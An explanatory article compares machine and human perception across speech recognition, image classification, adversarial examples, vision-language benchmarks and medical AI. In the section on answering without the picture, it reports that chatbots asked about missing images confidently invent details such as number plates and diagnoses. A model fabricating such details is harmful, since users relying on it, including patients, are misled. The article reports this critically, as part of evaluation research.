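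In August 2017 Microsoft reached 5.1%, which equalled IBM's figure for humans. But Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, tested the system only on Switchboard, so the result did not show whether the larger gap on CallHome had closed.

The machine's mistakes were mostly like those people make. When Stolcke and Droppo showed conference visitors a human and a machine transcript of the same remark, the visitors picked out the human one only 53% of the time, close to chance. The most noticeable difference was that the system often confused "uh" with "uh-huh", which people seldom do. "Uh" signals that a speaker wants to go on talking and "uh-huh" that a listener is following, so anyone taking part in a conversation has to tell them apart.

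### New photographs and other speakers

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested how far ImageNet scores depended on the particular test photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the original instructions for checking them. Every network did worse on the new set, most by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 83% to 72% with one guess per image. With five guesses, it fell by 6 points, about as much as the field had gained in five years.

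The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the drop did not come from researchers spending a decade tuning their networks to the old test set, because the newest networks had the most tuning and should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and that networks are very sensitive to small differences of this kind.

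Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained why the new set was harder in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). To match the difficulty of the two sets, Recht and colleagues had used the share of workers who agreed that a photograph showed the named object. Only a few workers saw each photograph, so some unclear photographs got a high share by luck. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the shares again and corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

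That is a good explanation of why networks scored lower, but people's scores barely changed on the same photographs. When Shankar and colleagues tested five people on a mix of old and new images, each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by at most one point. The networks lost 5 to 8 points on the new images, even with the corrected labels.

Speech systems had a similar problem with some speakers. Darwiche had remarked in 2017 that telephone systems often fail unless callers hide their accents. Koenecke and colleagues measured one such gap in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using excerpts matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's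 system performed best, but its error rate for Black speakers was still 27%, three years after the company's research system had reached 5.1% on Switchboard.

Koenecke and colleagues also compared identical short phrases spoken by both groups. The systems still made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers, so the main problem was pronunciation rather than unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary. The likely cause is too few Black speakers in the training recordings. Part of the gap may be regional, since the white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States.

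### Texture, shape and shortcuts

LeCun and colleagues described the later layers of an image network as responding to whole objects, so the network ought to recognize objects by their shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then picked one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right answer. Four networks classified the same images.

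When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time. It usually matched the texture instead, for example by labeling a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The other three networks matched the shape 17% to 43% of the time. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

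Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every image in the ImageNet training set in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer identified the object. A network of the same design, trained on these images, classified by shape 81% of the time. It also handled most kinds of visual noise and distortion better, though it had not been trained on any of them.

Ordinary ImageNet training doesn't require a network to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested one network that processed only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate one patch to another. The right label was among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet photographs, but for 10% of the repainted pictures, even after training on them.

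Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and other colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A clear case is a network that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach, because grass was a good predictor of cows in training even though it has nothing to do with being a cow. Texture is a less clear case, because elephant skin is evidence of an elephant. The network's mistake is to rely on it when the shape plainly contradicts it. Some systems for reading X-rays and for answering questions about pictures have also learned shortcuts.

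### Adversarial examples

The strangest failures are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a system gets them wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple recipe. Backpropagation can work out the slope of the error for each pixel just as it does for each weight. The recipe then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the error:

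altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the image, y the right label, θ the network's weights and J the error. ∇ₓ J is the list of slopes, one for each pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. ε sets the size of the step. In the best-known example, GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 58% confidence. After a change too small to see, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99% confidence.

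A single unit is enough to show why such small changes matter. Suppose its inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a picture, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and its output is simply their weighted sum. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Half the weights are +0.02 and half are −0.02, and a certain photograph of a cat scores +1. Now darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, which is nothing much. But there are 10,000 of them, so together they lower it by

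0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2,

and the score falls from +1 to −1. The unit now answers "dog", though no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of the brightness range. In a picture of only 100 pixels, the same step would have lowered the score by 0.02.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as much. This is why a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify one that looks perfect.

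The units in a deep network usually respond linearly over wide ranges, which makes training easier, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this leaves the network open to the same attack as a single weighted sum. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way. Including altered digits in the training reduced the error on such digits to 17.9%. Later researchers found that networks trained this way often still fail against attacks that take many small steps instead of one.

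Simple linear classifiers also have this weakness, so it isn't unique to deep learning. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network can at least represent a function that resists these attacks, which a linear classifier can't. Training a network to learn that function is difficult.

Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures so that a network misread them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The faint patterns in the altered pictures must therefore be real clues to what ordinary photographs show, although people can't see them. On this view, the first network had learned something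 true about its data, but quite different from what people use to recognise things.

### Performance and competence

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine, like a person, can fail a test because of the conditions rather than a lack of ability.

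He and Zhenglong Zhou had already shown people images that had fooled networks, including abstract patterns that a network had labeled as everyday objects, and asked them which label the machine had chosen. People picked the right one far more often than chance. Some of these errors look less strange when people also have to choose from the machine's list of labels. Restricting the choices makes the least difference for the panda image, because people can't see what was changed in it.

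People also have illusions. In one by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, two squares of a chequerboard are exactly the same grey, but the one in shadow looks much lighter. The mistake comes from a useful ability, allowing for shadows when judging a surface's colour, so nobody concludes from it that people can't see brightness. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool networks also made people err more often when they saw them for less than a tenth of a second. People recover with more time, whereas an ordinary image network gives the same wrong answer however often it sees the picture.

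Before concluding from a failure that a system lacks an ability, a critic has to rule out other causes, such as an unfair test format. Even a real weakness may come from the training data rather than from deep learning itself. ResNet-50 relied more on texture than on shape because texture worked on its training pictures, and the same design relied more on shape after training on different pictures.

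Successes need to be interpreted with the same care. The network that saw only tiny patches got 70% on ImageNet, but nobody would say it could recognise the shape of a cat. Researchers can check for an ability by varying whatever the test held constant, as Geirhos and colleagues did with texture. A system that keeps succeeding through many such changes probably has the ability, because fewer shortcuts could explain its results.

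### More varied data, and the position by 2025 and 2026

The main reply to these criticisms has been to train on more varied data. More data alone had not been enough, as Shankar and colleagues found that even networks trained on a thousand times more images than ImageNet contains lost accuracy on the new photographs. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million pictures and their captions on the internet. Without using ImageNet's training labels, it got 76% of ImageNet photographs right, the same as an older network that had used those labels. CLIP got 60% of sketches of the same objects right, compared with 25% for the older network.

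The internet is full of sketches, though, so they weren't really new to CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) by training similar networks on ordinary photographs only, after removing drawings and other renditions. Much of the advantage disappeared. Varied data had made the systems more useful by including more kinds of pictures in the training set, but had done much less to help them handle styles that weren't in it.

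The gap between models and people has narrowed the most in how often they rely on shape to identify images. A Google network with 22 billion weights, trained on about 4 billion images, relied on shape 87% of the time in 2023, and Imagen, a Google system trained to generate pictures, reached 99% when researchers used it as a classifier. People score about 96%. For models that take both pictures and text, the figure depends partly on how the question is worded. Gavrikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could raise one model's figure from 49% to 72% just by rewording the prompt.

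Progress on adversarial examples has been slower. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, the best defence that Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 got about 74% right under a standard attack, while ordinary networks score around 99% without an attack. People got only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because the attack had made some of them ambiguous to anyone. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people by scaling up the same methods would take an impractical amount of computing power. In ordinary tests, though, some of the apparent fragility comes from bad labelling. Guo found that, among the new photographs Recht and colleagues had collected, 67% of those that all 66 networks misclassified had wrong labels.

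Speech recognition in noise is close to human level, at least for clear speakers of a major language. Patman and Chodroff (2024) tested British listeners and several systems on sentences played over steady noise or pub noise. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it did about as well as they did. The other systems did worse than people. Whisper was trained on about five million hours of audio, which would take a person about 570 years of nonstop listening to hear.

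Whisper also sometimes invents text, an error that a low word error rate can hide. Koenecke and other colleagues reported in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that about 1% of the transcripts they checked from an earlier version contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, some of them violent. This happened more often with speakers who have aphasia, a language disorder, apparently because their recordings contain longer silences.

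## Chatbots that look at pictures

The networks in the ImageNet contest could only choose from a fixed list of labels. Leading chatbots now accept pictures along with text, and users can ask anything about a picture, from what a sign says to whether two lines on a chart cross. Since 2024 researchers have found that these models fail at some visual tasks that most people find easy, and that they do surprisingly well on picture tests even when they aren't shown the pictures. Scores on the easy tasks rose steeply in 2026.

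### How a picture gets into a language model

A language model works on lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word, so a picture has to be converted into lists of numbers too. The software first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

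A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes it in the context of the rest of the picture. A step called projection then converts these lists to the length that the language model uses for words. In Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, that length is 7,168 numbers, according to Hugging Face's specifications page, *Kimi K3*. The language model then processes the picture's lists and the words of the question together in one sequence. Some models, such as the one described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), accept text, images and video mixed in any order.

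A chatbot can lose detail at several points. The software may shrink a large picture before cutting it up, which can erase thin lines. The encoder usually processes the picture without using the question, so it produces the same lists whether the user asks which city a photograph shows or how many cables cross in it. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues call this "late fusion" in *Vision language models are blind* (2024). They suspected that encoders trained mostly on natural images might not capture the exact size and position of simple shapes. Even if the lists contain the detail, the language model must have learned to use it. A model that reasons in written steps also has to put what it sees into words, which don't capture the exact curve of a line very well.

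The encoder is also a tiny part of the model. Kimi K3's has 401 million of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, or about one in 7,000. That fraction understates how much of the model handles vision, because the language model's own layers process the picture too.

### Crossing lines and overlapping circles

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues wanted a test of seeing that, like an eye chart, needed almost no knowledge or reasoning. They couldn't use actual eye charts because GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, already read them very well. The symbols on an eye chart are separate, so they instead drew shapes that touch, overlap or lie close together. They made 1,800 drawings for the first task, each showing two bent lines that cross zero, one or two times. They varied the image size and line thickness, and worded each question in two ways.

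| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 91% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
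| Count the paths between two stations on a map | 33% | 49% | 58% |
| All tasks | 24% | 58% | 78% |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues assumed that people would score 100%. The models did much better, in some cases almost perfectly, when the shapes were further apart. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

One of the paper's own experiments shows that its title is misleading. The researchers trained a linear probe, which is little more than a single weighted sum, on the output of the vision encoder in each of two small open models. The probes could tell whether two circles touched and how many times two lines crossed with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoders had captured the information, and it was still there after projection, but the language models failed to turn it into the right answer. This is more hopeful than blindness, since further training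 might teach a language model to use the information it already receives.

Researchers still use the test. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) uses it because its plain drawings give a model no context to guess from.

### Models against children

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) based the 388 questions in *BabyVision* on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, leaving out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. There are 22 types of question, including mazes, finding the odd one out, counting stacked blocks and following tangled lines. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%.

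Eighty children, twenty each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, took a 20-question version of the test. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores from the results chart: 40% for the three-year-olds, 45% for Gemini 3 Pro, 65% for the six-year-olds and 88% for the twelve-year-olds. Most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds.

This comparison is rougher than the headlines suggest. Each of the 20 questions is worth five points, so Gemini beat the three-year-olds by one question. The children all came from one school. Chen and colleagues also write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 40%. The gap between the models and adults on the full test is much more reliable.

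The models' abilities were also very uneven. On one kind of line-following puzzle, Gemini got 83% and most other models got nothing right. On a task that involved counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, no model got more than about 21%, while the adults made no mistakes.

Chen and colleagues blame what they call the "verbalization bottleneck", meaning that models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it and lose whatever language can't express. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. A person would just follow each line with a finger. Gemini described each route in words ("curves down", "goes up to green"), switched to another line at a crossing and so put two of the three items in the wrong bins.

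Chen and colleagues' training experiment fits this explanation. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,400 similar puzzles by rewarding right answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on tracking lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They think this kind of training mostly encourages longer written reasoning, which doesn't help much with following a line.

In another experiment, they asked image generators to draw the solution onto the picture, so the answer needed no words. The best one, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right overall and didn't solve a single maze. If words were the only obstacle, drawing should have helped more, but these were different models, built to make pictures rather than solve puzzles.

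### Answering without the picture

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without attaching any pictures. The models should have asked for the image, but on average they described details of it, without any sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. They made up car number plates and medical diagnoses. If a user's upload fails, a model could confidently describe a picture it never received.

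The researchers then tested four models on six standard benchmarks with the pictures or videos removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

A model can pass a picture test from the text alone in several ways. The question may give the answer away, or the wrong options may be implausible. The test may have leaked into the training data. The questions may also follow patterns because of how people wrote them. Suppose a test's writers mostly asked "Is there a fracture?" when there was one, so the answer is yes in 80% of the examples. A model that always says yes then gets 80% of them right. This is another example of shortcut learning, in which the model relies on the text instead of the picture.

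Asadi and colleagues showed how far such patterns can go by training a small text-only model on the public questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison was uneven because the small model had trained on more than half a million questions from the same benchmark. Still, a model can do well on this benchmark without any X-rays, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can read them.

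Part of the 70% to 80% figure comes from lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with pictures and guesses at random without them would still score about 50%, which is 62.5% of its original accuracy. But guessing doesn't explain the whole figure. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 got 829 of 1,730 right without the pictures, or 48%, almost twice what guessing would give.

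The same problem affects the proposed remedy, which is to delete every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the picture. With three models, this removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. But three models guessing independently among four options would together hit the right answer on

1 − 0.75³ = 58%

of the questions. The text therefore gives away far fewer than three-quarters of the answers.

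The study's best evidence that models do use pictures comes from the questions left after the deletion. GPT-5.1 got 67% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right with the pictures and Gemini 3 Pro got 73%, although neither had answered any of them correctly without the pictures. But on a microscopy benchmark, the three models' scores fell to between 15% and 23%, about what guessing among five options would give. Part of that drop comes from the deletion itself, which leaves questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Still, a model that makes good use of pictures in one subject may make little use of them in another.

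Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use the picture. It is hard to tell from a single answer whether a model did, because it may use the picture and still give the same answer it would have given without one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats comparisons of answers with and without the picture as indirect evidence, and tests whether a model's internal numbers can be used to identify which answers relied on the text.

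### A shallow add-on or a temporary gap

One interpretation of these results is that developers added vision to models built for language, so the models' understanding of images will stay shallow however large they become. Another is that better training and image tools can fix the failures within a model generation or two. The change in scores during 2026 helps decide between them.

The table compares models from the same three developers. The early scores come from Chen and colleagues and from Alibaba Cloud, and the July scores come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). ZeroBench is a set of much harder picture puzzles. "With Python" means the model could write and run small programs, for instance to enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel.

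| Models compared | BabyVision, early 2026 | BabyVision, July, with Python | ZeroBench, early 2026 | ZeroBench, July, no Python | ZeroBench, July, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 88.9% | 9% | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 | 14.2% | 81.2% | 3% | 17% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 and K3 | 36.5% | 85.7% | 9% | 23% | 41% |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest BabyVision score in July, 90.5%, close to the adults' 94.1%. In January the best model scored about half as high as the adults.

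We can't tell from the BabyVision columns how much of the rise came from better models and how much from Python, but the ZeroBench scores suggest that both mattered. Without Python, those scores roughly doubled in one case and rose more than fivefold in another, and adding Python then about doubled them again. The early ZeroBench figures may not be strictly comparable, because Moonshot counted a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

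It's debatable whether a model that measures pixels with a program is really seeing. People also use a finger or a pencil to solve a maze, and the model still has to work out where to look and what to measure. Scores with Python are relevant to anyone who wants a chart read correctly, but the scores without it show what a neural network can do alone, and those are still low on ZeroBench.

The rise is strong evidence that the design itself is not the barrier. Kimi K3 still has a small, separate encoder feeding a huge language model, and it scores 85.7% on BabyVision. The stage at which developers combine pictures and text also seems to matter. In experiments reported in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), mixing pictures in from the start of training worked better than adding them late, so "bolted on" describes a choice that developers can change.

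A single benchmark is limited evidence. BabyVision's puzzles have been public since January, and developers can easily train on similar ones. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic perception, the same July models scored only 47% to 60%. Moonshot gives no human score, so the size of the remaining gap with humans is unclear, but the models hadn't mastered everything Moonshot considers basic.

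Newer models have kept improving on practical material. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports results for Chartography, a test of reading specialised graphics such as survival curves, contour maps and candlestick charts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly matched adults on BabyVision when using Python, scored 45% on Chartography. Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, scored 53.6%, and the leaders, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 71%.

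## Reading X-rays and diagnosing patients

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction could be right and the advice wrong if machines read scans better than people but hospitals still needed more radiologists.

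The ten years are now up, and the advice looks bad. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota now has about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the average salary at $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. In Spain, José Luis del Cura, who heads a radiology department in San Sebastián, says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that the number of radiologists has risen and demand for them has risen even more.

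Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He still thought the general direction was right, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", not replacing them. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he had admitted his job predictions were wrong.

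It is less clear whether he was right about AI's ability. Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing that radiologists would have a "silicon-based colleague" that matches or exceeds their performance. There is good evidence for this on some narrow tasks, but many early systems did well in tests for reasons that had little to do with disease.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues tested whether a deep learning model trained at some hospitals would work at others. They had about 158,000 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the other two sources.

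The measure of performance was the AUC, which is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have scored 0.861 on the NIH and Mount Sinai test.

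The network could easily have learned to do something like that. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, because hospitals use different-looking tokens. The token is a shortcut, like the grass that helped a network recognise cows.

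A made-up example shows why training favours the token. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 patients' X-rays from each of two hospitals. Of these patients, 900 at hospital A and 100 at hospital B have pneumonia. A cloudy patch appears in the lungs of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. Only hospital A's X-rays have a token.

| What the X-ray shows | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without pneumonia |
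|---|---|---|
| Token and cloudy patch | 720 | 20 |
| Token only | 180 | 80 |
| Cloudy patch only | 80 | 180 |
| Neither | 20 | 720 |

To make the fewest errors, the network should give the more common answer in each row. That means "pneumonia" whenever there is a token and "no pneumonia" whenever there isn't, whatever the lungs look like. This rule gets

720 + 180 + 180 + 720 = 1,800

of the 2,000 X-rays right, or 90%. Going by the cloudy patch gets only 1,600 right, or 80%. New test X-rays from the same two hospitals would also make the token look like the better guide.

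Suppose that a year later half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia. The token no longer carries any information, and the network's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. Diagnosing from the cloudy patch would still be 80% accurate. At a third hospital that doesn't use tokens, the network would miss every case of pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment by choosing which X-rays to train on. When pneumonia was equally common in the NIH and Mount Sinai training sets, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from the training hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one set as in the other, the network did better on new X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

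The COVID-19 pandemic produced even worse data, because researchers in a hurry often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same collections but fell to the 0.70s on X-rays from elsewhere. To find out why, the researchers mapped which pixels most affected the answer, and these were often in the text markers and at the edges of the picture, outside the lungs. They also found that swapping the markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients changed the networks' scores, which is better evidence than the maps alone because it shows the effect of changing one thing.

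In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Michael Roberts, Derek Driggs and colleagues (2021) found 2,212 papers and preprints from January to October 2020 that might be relevant. They reviewed the 62 that passed their quality checks and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some teams had used X-rays of children aged one to five as their examples without COVID-19 and X-rays of adults as their examples with it. A network can get a high score on such data by telling children from adults.

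These studies are strong evidence against trusting a system's score when it was tested at the hospitals that supplied its training data. They are much weaker evidence against deep learning, because the problem came from how people assembled the data, and Zech and colleagues largely removed it by balancing the data. To find out whether a system helps patients, researchers have to compare results in ordinary care with and without it.

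### A trial with 100,000 women

The best such evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). With AI, a commercial program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

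This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If work is measured by the number of readings, about one mammogram in eight must still have been read twice.

The main question was whether the saving led to more missed cancers. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% difference, which AusDoc's headline calls a cut, could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

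Screening with AI also had a higher sensitivity, 80.5% against 73.8%, and this difference is probably not chance. Sensitivity here means

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Screening with AI missed 19.5% of cancers, or 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. That implies a total of 7.9 cancers per 1,000 (1.55 ÷ 0.195), of which screening found 6.4. The same calculation for screening without AI gives a total of 6.7, of which screening found 5.0. Screening with AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, which agrees with the 29% increase that Lund University reports.

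But there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Because women were assigned to AI at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers that AI helped find would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would probably have grown until the next screening, so finding them early may have helped, but others might never have harmed anyone. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and only longer follow-up can show whether AI saves lives.

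Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, even though finding more cancers usually means more false alarms. That is an impressive result for deep learning in real use, but it doesn't show that the program could work alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, quoted in the managed care journal AJMC, thinks the results may justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload and free them for other tasks.

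### Chatbots on difficult scans

The Swedish program does one job, while a radiologist has to recognise thousands of conditions across the whole body. General models such as chatbots can attempt the whole range. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tested five such models in August 2025 on 50 difficult cases, a mixture of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each case had a single correct diagnosis that a reader could work out from the images alone. An exact diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point.

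| Who read the scans | Average score |
|---|---|
| Four qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Four trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The trainees' score of 45% is doubtful, because Datta and colleagues also report that the trainees got 53% to 58% on each of the three types of scan, and those figures can't average 45%. Either way, the trainees beat every model. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5, which still got 25% when told to reason briefly.

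Two radiologists picked the cases for their difficulty, so the scores don't show how often a chatbot would misread an ordinary X-ray. The scores are also rough, because there were only 50 cases and four people in each group. But the organisers searched the internet for copies of the images and found none, so the models probably hadn't seen them in training. That is an advantage over benchmarks on which, as Asadi and colleagues found, a model can do well without being given any X-rays.

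Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did better. In November 2025 the same laboratory reported that it scored 51%, above the trainees' 45% but far below the qualified radiologists. Models have since improved greatly on other visual tests, including BabyVision, so we can't infer from these scores how the best models of December 2026 would do. The scores do rule out one version of Hinton's forecast, because in late 2025, nine years after he made it, the leading general models were still well behind specialists on hard scans.

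### Diagnosing simulated patients

The language models scored much higher when they worked from text. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general doctors got 36.1%. On 325 more typical cases, all patients admitted to hospital by an emergency department, the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. The doctors could use reference materials. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that without them, doctors got only 22% of the hard cases right.

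Microsoft's researchers had described an earlier version of the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only the information requested. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the treatment would be largely the same.

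MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a list of the most likely diseases, one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and one who objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked early whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

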